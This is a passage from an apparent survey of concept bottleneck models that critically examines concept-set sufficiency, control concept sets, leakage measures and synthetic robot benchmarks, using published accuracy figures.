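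When Tan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the ten restaurant concepts without allowing for bad labels, it scored 3.3 points lower than its unrestricted version. They then blended the texts, concept labels and ratings of pairs of training examples. This made the model less sensitive to individual errors and reduced the gap to 0.2 points. On films, where the label is only positive or negative, the model scored 99.69 per cent with the same method and eight concepts, compared with 99.13 per cent without the concept layer.

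The gap of 0.2 points with ten concepts is only slightly smaller than the gap of 0.4 with four, and the larger collection includes reviews from another website. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures whether the six extra concepts added anything the four lacked.

Newer methods choose concepts by looking at where a model fails. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Text Bottleneck Models (2023) repeatedly prompt a language model for new concepts, using examples that the current concept model misclassifies. A 2025 method by Bhan and colleagues ranks automatically discovered candidates by importance and adds them until the contribution of a side channel levels off. That gives a natural stopping point, but it can only show that the available candidates have no more useful information to add, so a concept that nobody proposed can still be missing.

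### Four concepts from film reviews

One can also look for concepts inside a trained model instead of naming them first. Yeh and colleagues did this with a network that correctly classified 90 per cent of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for directions in the network's internal activity that preserve its predictions and respond to similar ten-word passages. They found four, with a completeness score of 0.97. Since guessing is right half the time, this score corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 89 per cent.

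The table lists frequent words in the passages closest to each direction. The last column gives the network's average score after Yeh and colleagues appended five of these passages to every test review. The average was 0.516 before the additions. A higher score means a more positive prediction.

| Concept | Frequent words | Score after adding passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.103 |
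| 2 | not, too, even, never, doesn't | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good, character, life | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.678 |

Yeh and colleagues interpret the first concept as direct criticism and the second as negativity expressed through words like "not". The third seems to concern the plot and is mildly positive, while the fourth is strong praise.

These meet the basic definition of a concept, because a reader can check whether a passage contains direct criticism. They can also appear in a review with the opposite label, since a reviewer who liked a film may still call one scene awful. They also suggest that the network responds more to evaluative wording than to, say, the names of actors.

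But explaining a negative review with "it contains direct criticism" adds little to "it is negative", because we still don't know whether the reviewer disliked the acting, the plot or the length. "Weaker negativity" has the same problem and adds only how negative the review is. The second concept even contains the label itself in places, since its frequent words include the numbers 1 and 2, which Yeh and colleagues take to be very low ratings that reviewers wrote into their texts.

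Named aspects restate the label to a lesser extent. "Service: negative" includes a judgement, but it also identifies what is being judged, and it doesn't determine the overall rating. Abraham and colleagues print a four-star review that describes horrid service. "The food took 45 minutes" contains no judgement, so a model that used it would have to learn how much a long wait matters. The closer a concept is to such a fact, the more an accurate prediction reveals about the reasons for the rating. Users can correct the waiting time without overruling the verdict, which is more or less what they do when they delete "direct criticism".

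### News topics and the cost of unnamed features

AnyBottle starts its search for concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a huge number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nobody labels these features in advance. Stammer and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, on the same internal activity, then select features that let a smaller model reproduce the teacher's answers.

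Each round begins with the texts on which the small model differs most from the teacher. The method finds words in them that influence the teacher but not the small model, and looks for features that are active on those words. It adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference and retrains the small model. The process ends when the difference is small enough or adding features no longer reduces it.

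They tested this on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and on PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify a sentence's role in a medical abstract. The table compares the selected features with all active features in the dictionary. Accuracy gives equal weight to every class.

| Task | Features | Number | Accuracy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Selected | 93.7 | 90.36% | 0.469 |
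| AG News | Full dictionary | 31,477 | 90.42% | 0.327 |
| PubMed-20k | Selected | 100.0 | 76.03% | 0.526 |
| PubMed-20k | Full dictionary | 25,893 | 73.58% | 0.453 |

The number of selected features is an average over three runs. On news topics, about 94 features are enough to score within 0.18 points of the teacher, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A short list can therefore perform almost as well as one more than 300 times as long.

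It is less clear whether the features on the short list are concepts. Explainability is scored by having one language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another use the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A correlation of 0.469 means a description accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation. The selected features are easier to describe than the average feature in the dictionary, but the descriptions miss most of what they respond to. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that 94 features are enough than that 94 nameable concepts would be.

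The method also depends on its teacher. When Stammer and colleagues used a language model that hadn't been trained for the news task as the teacher, the selected set shrank to 30 features, accuracy fell to 70.5 per cent and explainability fell to 0.094. In the same experiment, a classifier using the language model's full dictionary reached 88.25 per cent, so the dictionary contained useful features that the method didn't select with the weak teacher. Stammer and colleagues also warn that a teacher that relies on a misleading shortcut will pass it on.

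### What accuracy on text can show

Stammer and colleagues argue that a feature that closely follows the label isn't necessarily a problem. In their view, if a broad distinction really separates the classes, a broad concept is a sufficient description and not a shortcut. They are right about sufficiency, since "this article is about sport" may be all that a topic classifier needs. But their argument leaves open whether the task has simpler parts that people can check.

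The choice of label also affects how much a comparison can reveal. On restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues' unrestricted models scored 0.94 to 0.98 at separating positive from negative, but 0.60 to 0.70 at predicting the exact number of stars. (The score combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum.) The easier version leaves out three-star reviews, many of which mix praise and complaints, so it removes the cases where the balance between aspects matters most. In that version, changing a review's comments on noise from negative to positive shifts the share of positive labels by only 8 percentage points, compared with 77 for food, so a concept set could omit noise and lose very little accuracy.

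High accuracy on positive-or-negative sentiment is therefore weak evidence for a concept set, especially one that contains general praise and criticism. The five-star results with named aspects are more informative because they show that a layer with four numbers can come within half a point of an unrestricted model. But because of joint training, we can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from food, service, ambiance and noise as people understand them.

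## Whether the accuracy comes from what the concepts mean

A model that predicts star ratings using only food, service, ambiance and noise may do well for reasons that have little to do with what those words mean. One test is to replace the concepts with irrelevant words and see whether accuracy falls. Another is to measure whether the model's concept values contain more information about the label than the concepts themselves do.

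### Roman law and random strings

A *control concept set* is a list of irrelevant or nonsense words used in place of the real concepts, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a model does about as well with the control set, its accuracy with the real concepts is not evidence for them.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried two control sets on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 everyday categories. One set contains words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes" and "magistrate". The other contains 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan". They compared both sets with relevant concepts that the language model GPT-3 had written for the categories.

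A vision-language model called SAIL scores how well each word matches each photograph, so nobody has to label the photographs. The detectors learn to predict these scores from the output of an ordinary image network, and a final layer predicts the category from the detectors' estimates.

When the detectors and the final layer were both linear, the model was right more than 85 per cent of the time with either control set. With relevant concepts, it was right 88 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on how Tapli and colleagues trained the final layer. An unrestricted classifier using the same image network reached 91 per cent. So a model with meaningless concepts could achieve almost all of the accuracy.

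The Roman-law set is an imperfect control because it includes words like "handle" and "military" that describe some photographs. The random strings don't have this problem, and they gave much the same result.

### How a linear model can undo its concepts

The image network represents a photograph as a list of numbers, z. Linear detectors multiply z by a matrix A, which has one row per concept, to get the concept scores, Az. The final layer multiplies these scores by another matrix, B, so the model computes BAz.

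An unrestricted linear classifier computes Vz, where V is whatever matrix works best. If A is invertible, training can arrive at B = VA⁻¹, and then

BAz = VA⁻¹Az = Vz

The concept model gives exactly the same answers as the unrestricted one. The names of the concepts appear nowhere in this calculation.

Suppose the image network produces only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best score for "badger" is 3z₁ − z₂. The detector for "jurisprudentes" happens to output z₁ + z₂, and the detector for "fifth" outputs z₁ − z₂. The final layer can add the first score to twice the second:

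(z₁ + z₂) + 2(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ − z₂

This model recognises badgers as well as any linear classifier can, but its explanation for a badger combines two unrelated words, "jurisprudentes" and "fifth", with twice as much weight on "fifth".

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of a linear concept model doesn't depend on the concept set at all, which is true only if the set is large and varied enough. With fewer concepts than there are numbers in z, the detectors discard some of the information, and the choice of concepts starts to matter. But the lists in this line of work are long. The image network in the experiment outputs 2,048 numbers, and the relevant set has 4,751 concepts. The map also doesn't have to be exactly invertible, as long as it preserves whatever separates the categories.

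The argument also applies to good concepts. When a linear model uses a sensible list, its detectors may well respond to the right things, but its accuracy can't show that they do, because a nonsense list could have given about the same accuracy.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports results that fit this argument. In its method, LaBo, GPT-3 writes candidate concepts for each class, a selection step keeps 50 of them, and CLIP scores photographs against the list. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy with all the training data was 85.7 per cent with the selected concepts and 85.1 per cent with concepts drawn at random from the candidates. With one training photograph per class, the figures were 63.0 and 59.2 per cent. The choice of concepts mattered more when the final layer had too few examples to learn to compensate for a poor choice. The random draw is a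 weaker control than Roman law, though, because GPT-3 had written even the randomly drawn concepts for the class in question.

### Non-linear detectors and shorter explanations

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step, a ReLU, inside the detectors. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so different inputs can produce the same output and no later layer can fully undo the step.

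With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, and results varied more between training runs. The ReLU reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0 to 82.3 per cent. Training the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier raised it to about 85.5 per cent.

The drop of 25 points shows that the words now matter. But it also implies that the model with random strings was still right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing among 100 categories. The detectors have a ReLU between two linear layers, so the model's final layer can still undo the second linear layer and use the ReLU's output. That output apparently contains a lot of information about the photograph even when the detectors have learned to predict nonsense.

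This affects the completeness score, which measures accuracy relative to chance. If chance is 1 per cent, the relevant concepts score about (85.5 − 1) / (91.3 − 1) = 0.94. If the control set's accuracy replaces chance in the formula, they score about (85.5 − 60) / (91.3 − 60) = 0.81. The second score is a better estimate of how much the concepts' meaning contributes, and it would be easy to report alongside the first.

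Another remedy is to limit how many concepts the final layer may use for each class. VLG-CBM, a 2024 method that trains detectors on labels from Grounding DINO, measures this with the *number of effective concepts*, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. In the badger example, a limit of one would leave the model with a multiple of either z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − z₂, and neither can equal 3z₁ − z₂. Such a limit should reduce accuracy less when the concepts are real, because a few well-chosen ones can provide much of the information needed to identify a badger. Using fewer concepts also makes the explanation easier to read.

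But the limit applies to each class separately, so a model that distinguishes 200 bird species with five concepts each can use up to 1,000 different concepts. A strict limit also penalises tasks in which many findings each matter a little, even if people can name all of them.

### Scoring a concept set before training

Training a model on every candidate list and its controls takes time, so Tapli and colleagues also propose a score that needs no training. They assume a good explanation is short, so a photograph should match a few concepts strongly and the rest weakly.

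For each photograph, they standardise SAIL's match scores, keep the 100 highest and turn them into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of concept j is

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is its standardised score and the sum runs over the 100 concepts. They then compute the entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, and average it over all photographs. Entropy is close to 0 if one concept takes nearly the whole share, and it is ln 100 = 4.61 if all 100 match equally well. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally strong matches that would produce the same entropy, which the table shows in brackets.

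| Concept set | Everyday objects (ImageNet100) | Birds (CUB) | Scenes (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 (39) | 4.31 (74) | 3.08 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.50 (90) | 4.49 (89) | 4.51 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.57 (96) | 4.55 (95) | 4.57 (96) |

With SAIL, the relevant sets have the lowest entropy on all three collections, though the difference is small for birds. The pattern mostly disappears with the three other vision-language models that Tapli and colleagues tested, including CLIP. In four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the Roman-law words have lower entropy than the relevant concepts. With CLIP on everyday objects, the two sets are practically tied, at 4.480 and 4.479. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, but their figures don't support that.

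They also tested whether the score could be used to find bad concepts in a set that was 75 per cent bird attributes and 25 per cent random words. They repeatedly removed whichever concept lowered the entropy most, and compared this with removing concepts at random. They report that random words made up 17.9 per cent of the concepts removed using entropy and 13.7 per cent of those removed at random.

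The description of these percentages can't be right. A quarter of the set consists of random words, so about 25 per cent of the concepts removed at random should be random words, not 13.7 per cent. If the description were right, the entropy method would be worse than chance at finding random words.

More plausibly, each figure is the share of all the random words that the procedure had removed by the end. Random removal would then have removed about 13.7 per cent of the whole set. If the entropy method removed the same number of concepts, about a third of those it removed were random words (0.179 × 25 / 13.7 = 33 per cent), compared with the quarter expected by chance. On this reading, the method works a little better than chance and leaves most of the random words in place.

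The score measures how selectively a vision-language model responds to a list of words, so even a reliable version would not measure sufficiency. A list of the category names would probably score very well, and a list missing one decisive concept might score no worse than the full list.

### Machine-written concepts that no photograph can show

People can also check concepts directly. Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate LaBo's five highest-weighted concepts for each of 20 classes in each of the 11 datasets. Three workers rated each concept.

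The workers first looked at ten photographs of the class that each concept was supposed to describe, and on average thought the concept applied to 24.0 per cent of them. They then looked at the ten photographs that CLIP had matched most strongly with the concept, and found it in only 14.1 per cent. They judged 4.8 per cent of the concepts non-visual and 8.0 per cent nonsensical, and 10.2 per cent contained words they didn't know.

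Yang and colleagues conclude that the concepts are "largely understandable, visual, and factual". "Understandable" and "visual" are defensible, but "factual" is hard to reconcile with concepts that fit fewer than one in four photographs of their own class. Some of the shortfall comes from the photographs, since a bird's belly may be out of sight and two of the datasets have very small, blurry images. These problems explain the shortfall less well in CLIP's own top ten photographs, because CLIP ranked those above all the others.

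LaBo's concepts for flowers show how little such failures affect accuracy. For the Barberton daisy, the three highest-weighted concepts are that its scientific name is *Taraxacum officinale*, that it is named after the city of Barberton and that it belongs to the daisy family. The first is false, because *Taraxacum officinale* is the dandelion. The second may be true, but a photograph can't show what a flower is named after. The model nevertheless identified 99.35 per cent of the test flowers correctly, compared with 99.45 per cent for an unrestricted classifier.

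Yang and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet with text from Wikipedia and from the dictionary WordNet. Workers rated both replacements lower than GPT-3's concepts, but accuracy with all the training data was between 83.9 and 84.1 per cent in all three cases. Accuracy alone would therefore give a developer no basis for choosing between these lists.

Another example is "loud, rasping voice", which a language model proposed as a concept for recognising birds in photographs. Debole and colleagues found it in the final lists of two published methods, so their filters had not removed it. VLG-CBM's list for birds also includes "a trackpad or mouse", and LaBo's includes being named after the painter Grandma Moses.

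The trackpad is a mistake, but the voice is a more interesting failure because some birds do have one. A detector that works from photographs can only predict the voice from the bird's appearance, which means from its species or something close to it. The concept is then an indirect way of naming the label. Newer language models may write fewer false statements than GPT-3, but even a true statement about a bird's voice describes something a photograph can't show.

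### How a graded value carries extra information

A model can still use a sensible list of concepts in an unintended way, because a detector usually outputs a graded number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. With only these values, a model could do no better than guessing, which is right 50 per cent of the time, but this one was right 69 per cent of the time.

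A detector for 4s doesn't give all the other digits the same score. A 9 may get a slightly higher score than a 0, for example, because it looks more like a 4. The second step can learn which small differences go with odd digits. Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the detectors before they used any odd or even labels, so the scores carried this extra information without joint training.

In another experiment, they used concepts that have no meaning. They drew random boundaries through the space of all possible images, and each "concept" recorded which side of a boundary an image was on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

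| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes/no values | Accuracy with graded estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Leakage accounts only for the difference between the columns. The middle column uses the concepts' true values, and 100 meaningless concepts were still enough for 78 per cent accuracy, so a control set is useful even for a model that doesn't leak. The table also supports limiting the number of concepts, since meaningless concepts give much lower accuracy when there are two of them than when there are a hundred.

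The same thing happens with knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the grade from each of the ten findings alone. The table shows the error in the predicted grade, on the same scale as in Koh and colleagues' study. The last row uses the radiologists' own findings instead of a detector's estimates.

| How the model gets its findings | One finding, best to worst | All ten findings |
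|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' findings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with a single finding was almost as accurate as one with all ten. The true value of one finding could reduce the error only to 0.80, but its jointly trained value could reduce it to 0.44, so the jointly trained value mostly contained information other than the finding it was named after.

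The ten findings leave out very little, because the grade can be predicted to within about 0.16 from what the radiologists recorded (bottom right figure). Most of the 0.42 must therefore come from the detectors. The 0.16 is stronger evidence for the findings than any comparison with an unrestricted model, though it applies to a grade that the findings nearly define.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that influence each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both independently and jointly trained models. This fits the suspicion that bird-concept detectors respond to the species. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that heat-map methods may not suit concept models, so the maps are weaker evidence than the knee results.

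### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concept-task leakage, in which a concept's value carries extra information about the label, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries extra information about another concept. The paper illustrates inter-concept leakage with a cancer model that has one value for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and another for its stage (how far it has spread). Grade and stage are related but defined separately, and doctors need to know both. If the value for grade also reflects the stage, it may mislead a doctor who takes it at face value.

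Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two measures as follows:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)] / √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)))

Here c is a true concept value, ĉ is the model's estimate of it and y is the label. I is the information that two quantities share, and H is the uncertainty in a single quantity, both in bits.

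Suppose a model predicts whether a knee has severe arthritis, and half of the knees do, so the uncertainty in the label is 1 bit. The true bone spur value provides 0.20 bits of information about the label, and the model's estimate of it provides 0.35 bits. The concept-task leakage is then (0.35 − 0.20) / 1 = 0.15, which means the estimate removes 15 percentage points more of the uncertainty about the label than the true value would.

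For the tumour, suppose the true grade and stage share 0.10 bits of information, the model's estimates of them share 0.30 bits, and each estimate has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The inter-concept leakage is (0.30 − 0.10) / √(1 × 1) = 0.20.

Both measures compare totals, so information the detector misses can cancel out information that leaks in. If a poor detector misses 0.10 bits of the information about the label in the true bone spur value, but picks up 0.10 bits from elsewhere in the image, the leakage score is 0. A score of 0 is therefore weaker evidence that there is no leakage than a high score is that there is some. Measuring how much information the estimate adds about the label once the true value is known, I(ĉ; y | c), would avoid this cancellation.

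Parisini and colleagues show that concept accuracy is a poor substitute for such measures. They trained models on a small artificial task in which the task label is yes if either of two concepts is yes. As they gave less weight to the concept labels in training, the model's values for the first concept began to follow the task label instead of the concept. But when they turned the values into yes/no answers, a model with moderate leakage got the concepts right about as often as one without any.

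Interventions, which correct a model's concept values, reveal more. In the same task, the model without leakage became more accurate with each correction, while the leaky ones responded worse. If corrections make a model less accurate, it depends on information that the true values don't contain. Parisini and colleagues treat this as a sure sign of leakage, but they note that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. They report that their two scores are more reliable than earlier measures at predicting differences in how models respond to corrections.

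They trace leakage to several causes. The concept values may have room for too much information, the developer may have put too little weight on the concept labels, the second step may have the wrong form for the task, or the concept set may be incomplete. They found heavy leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers, whatever settings they chose.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage differently. They rank the concepts by how closely their true values follow the label, then check whether a model's estimates of the least relevant concepts predict the label better than the true values do. The leakage score runs from 0 to 1. On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's gender, VLG-CBM scored 0.98 out of 1 on the label and 0.92 on leakage. This helps explain how models with poor concept labels could do so well on that task. A model trained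 on the dataset's own concept labels also leaked, with a score of 0.41, much of it through "big lips" and "bald".

Moreau and colleagues trained a model to sort news items, each with a text and a picture, through concepts that a language model had proposed. The concepts it detected worst leaked the most information about the label, and concepts with more of this leakage also shared more unintended information with one another. These are correlations from one dataset. The model may be more likely to store other information in place of a concept that is hard to detect, or storing that information may make its estimates of the concept poor.

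They then added a penalty for leakage during training, and report that the model leaked much less while staying about as accurate as an unrestricted one. If so, the concepts might be close to sufficient for sorting news. But the "true" values are graded similarity scores from other models, and a score for "athletic competition" may already reflect how much an article resembles sports news in general. The penalty only removes information that these scores lack, so the result doesn't show how well a person's yes/no labels would have worked.

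### Leakage as a sign of missing concepts

Leakage can raise a model's accuracy most when its concepts leave out information that matters for the label. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on the majority task described earlier, in which the label is yes if at least two of three concepts are yes. They gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of the concepts. Without leakage, its accuracy should have been at most 75 per cent, which is what a network using the true values of the two concepts reached. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83 per cent, which is too high for three independent, balanced concepts.) The model exceeded 90 per cent when the weight on the concept labels was low enough.

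The model's values for the other two concepts contained information about the missing one. Either value predicted whether the missing concept was present with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent and the score should have been 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare, unlabelled value that could have stored the missing concept. The model didn't consistently use it that way, and the labelled values still contained information about the missing concept.

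The knee results show the same pattern. Compared with sequential training, joint training reduced the error by between 0.07 and 0.31 when the model used a single finding, but made no difference when it used all ten. The list of ten was nearly complete, so there was little to gain from passing extra information through them.

If a model does much better with joint training than with sequential training, or with graded concept values than with yes/no ones, the list of concepts is probably missing something useful. Mahinpei and colleagues make a similar suggestion, and propose that experts use the difference to revise the concepts or split them into more useful ones.

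But it isn't proof, because in the majority task the values leaked somewhat even when the model had labels for all three concepts. They predicted the concepts they weren't supposed to represent with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Joint training also helped on Koh and colleagues' bird task, where no attributes were missing, so leakage there probably made up for detector errors.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

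Most of this research treats leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends it, starting from the premise that real concept sets are usually incomplete. A model restricted to such a set loses accuracy, and few people will use an interpretable model that is clearly worse than an ordinary one.

In the paper's bird experiment, adding unnamed values to a shortened list of concepts raised accuracy, which shows that information outside the list can be very useful. This result isn't evidence that the extra information should be encoded in a value called "wing colour". The unnamed values form a side channel, which at least lets a reader see that the named concepts don't account for everything.

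Leakage can have other benefits. Debole and colleagues point to earlier work in which it made a model respond better to corrections, so they leave open whether developers should always avoid it. Parisini and colleagues suggest that inter-concept leakage can act as a backup. If the bone spur detector misses a spur, the value for joint narrowing may still contain some information about it, and the model gets the grade right. But a radiologist who corrects the narrowing value unknowingly deletes that information.

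Some of what the formulas count as leakage may not be a fault. Suppose the training labels only record whether a knee has bone spurs, but the detector gives larger spurs a higher value. Larger spurs go with higher grades, so the detector's value contains more information about the grade than the yes/no label does, and the leakage score is above zero. Most radiologists would probably still accept the value as a measure of bone spurs, and might prefer it to the label. But a value that responded to a hospital's stamp could get the same score, so the score alone can't show whether the leakage is a fault.

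The formulas don't distinguish these two cases. To do that, one would have to take X-rays with the same recorded value for bone spurs, sort them by the model's estimate and ask a radiologist what changes from one end to the other. If the spurs get bigger, the label was too coarse. If nothing about the spurs changes, the estimate has come to mean something else.

The experiments on leakage show that a leaky value can't be assumed to represent only the concept it is named after, and that correcting it may make the model's prediction worse. The argument for allowing leakage is that a model with an incomplete concept list loses accuracy without it. If so, there is reason to doubt that the usual lists are sufficient. A developer may reasonably tolerate leakage in a working product, but the product's accuracy is then weak evidence about whether the concept set is valid.

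## Experiments in which the right concepts are known in advance

On a real task, nobody knows the true concept set, so it is hard to tell whether a concept model's errors come from missing concepts, poor detectors or a weak architecture.

Researchers can know which concepts matter by inventing a task and writing the rule that turns concepts into labels. They can then change the concept set while keeping the images, labels and rule the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the set.

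Skirzyński and colleagues, who also compiled the survey of flawed concept datasets, built two tasks in which the right concepts are known in advance. Models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types in one task and check Sudoku boards in the other.

### Robots with a known rule

A robot is described by its head, body, ears, mouth, antennae, knees, elbows, hands and feet. Hands have six possible shapes and feet have ten, five pointy and five flat. The other seven features have two options each, which makes 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 different robots. The models receive pictures only 32 pixels wide, in which some features, such as knees, are very hard to make out.

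Each robot is either a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The documentation for the public code, PyPI's *Concept Benchmark*, gives weights for a simple version of the rule. A closed mouth adds 5 points, pointy feet add 8 and knees subtract 5. If robots that score 0 or more are Glorps, only those with knees, an open mouth and flat feet are Drents. That makes one robot in eight a Drent, which matches the paper's experiments with a simple rule, where 87.5 per cent of robots are Glorps. However, the documentation's written description of the rule contradicts these weights. The main experiments use a different rule, which also depends on elbows.

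Skirzyński and colleagues compared five concept sets.

| Concept set | Concepts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7 | Features in the form the rule uses, with feet either pointy or flat |
| Discovered | 12 | Features visible in a sample of robots, with one concept for each foot shape in the sample |
| Machine-labelled | 12 | The discovered concepts, with labels from a machine |
| Written by a language model | 12 | Concepts proposed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
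| CLIP words | 12 | Single words ranked by CLIP |

The "true" set is slightly misnamed, because it leaves out elbows.

The basic model is an ordinary concept bottleneck model whose second step adds up weighted concept values. To simulate a helpful expert, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced some of the model's concept values with the true ones, but only for robots whose predicted type had more than a 20 per cent chance of changing, given the uncertainty in the detectors' outputs. "Full correction" therefore means correcting every concept of these robots. Robots that the model misclassified with high confidence stay uncorrected.

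### The cost of a missing concept

The unrestricted model classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly. With the true set, the basic model started at 84.5 per cent and reached 92.0 per cent after full correction. With the discovered set, it started at 77.6 per cent and reached only 85.7 per cent.

Both models start out less accurate than the unrestricted one, so an ordinary accuracy comparison would have counted against both concept sets. Replacing the detectors' uncertain answers with perfect ones reveals a difference between the sets. Most of the true set's initial shortfall came from the detectors, but the discovered set still falls short after this correction.

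The discovered set falls short because it has concepts for only six of the ten foot shapes; the other four did not occur in the sample. A robot with one of those four gets a "no" for every foot concept, so its concept values don't show whether its feet are pointy or flat. After full correction, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly and 92 per cent of the rest. The true set also achieves 92 per cent, so the unseen feet account for essentially the whole shortfall. The figures imply that about four in ten robots had unseen feet (0.4 × 77 + 0.6 × 92 = 86).

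The sample contained enough information to avoid this failure. Anyone who had described the feet as "pointy" or "flat" could have labelled the new shapes too. The six specific concepts describe the familiar robots in more detail, but they don't extend to unfamiliar ones. A medical list could fail in the same way if it named each variety of bone spur seen at one hospital but had no general concept of a bone spur.

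Correction also has to be accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. With the true set, correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 per cent, but full correction raised it only to 86.0 per cent, because some of the expert's mistakes replaced values that the detectors had got right. For a concept that half the robots have, 80 per cent agreement with the truth corresponds to a kappa of 0.6, which is higher than the agreement between readers on many of the medical findings. The usual level of disagreement between readers could therefore eliminate the advantage of a good concept set.

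When a language model made the corrections instead of the expert, accuracy was lower, at 83.9 per cent after at most one correction. Nearly all of the difference came from the model's answers about knees, which were no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced only those answers with the expert's, accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent. Replacing the expert's answers about knees with the model's lowered accuracy to 84.0 per cent.

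A developer could also discard an important concept by mistake, as the knees show. In an earlier version of the study, Skirzyński and colleagues forced the second step to ignore knees. Training accuracy stayed at about 88 per cent, because the knee detector was no better than chance anyway. But with up to three perfect corrections per robot, ignoring knees took the model with the finer foot concepts from 6.9 percentage points above the unrestricted model to 8 points below it. The eight rare findings that Koh and colleagues dropped from their X-ray model might likewise have been useful once a radiologist supplied their values.

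### Why extra information paths did not help

Three architectures let through more information than one value per concept. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a list of numbers. A probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a range of possible values, to express uncertainty. An energy-based model (ECBM) scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. None of them made up for the missing concept, the shape of the feet, although the extra information might have let them pick it up from the image.

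The CEM did encode the shape of the feet. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell pointy from flat feet using only the CEM's lists of numbers for the foot concepts. When they trained and tested the classifier on robots with unseen foot shapes, it was right at least 99.4 per cent of the time in each of four runs. When they trained it on the familiar robots and tested it on the unseen shapes, it was right 90, 58, 30 and 48 per cent of the time.

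The information about unseen feet was therefore present, but mostly in a different form from the information about familiar feet. The CEM's second step had learned only from familiar feet, so it made little use of the information about unseen feet. Before any correction, the CEM was correct for 90 to 91 per cent of robots with familiar feet and 71 to 83 per cent of robots with unseen feet.

The ECBM has a different problem, which is that it uses one description of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concepts, its accuracy before correction rose in all four runs, from about 75 to 82 per cent on average. Learning the discovered concepts had evidently made the shared description less useful for predicting the label. Once someone corrects a concept, the ECBM predicts the label from the concept values instead of the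 image, so the missing foot shapes matter again.

Corrections have little effect in ProbCBM. The model replaces a corrected concept with one of two stored lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". It learns these lists by matching them to its own detector's output. If the detector can't recognise knees, the two lists end up nearly identical, so a correction barely changes the prediction. Under the simple rule, with the true set and perfect corrections, ProbCBM reached 91.6 per cent after full correction, compared with 97.3 per cent for the basic model.

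These results qualify the argument that side channels and leakage can compensate for an incomplete list of concepts. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment, unnamed values recovered much of the accuracy lost by shortening the list, but that model was trained on photographs of the species it had to recognise, whereas the robot models had no examples of the missing foot shapes. An extra path can carry information that the list omits, but the second step still has to learn how to use it.

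A leakage score doesn't reveal this weakness either. ProbCBM had the highest concept-task leakage of the four architectures (0.11), and the ECBM had almost none (0.002). The ECBM scores well because it initially predicts the label from the image without using its concept values.

### When correct answers make a model worse

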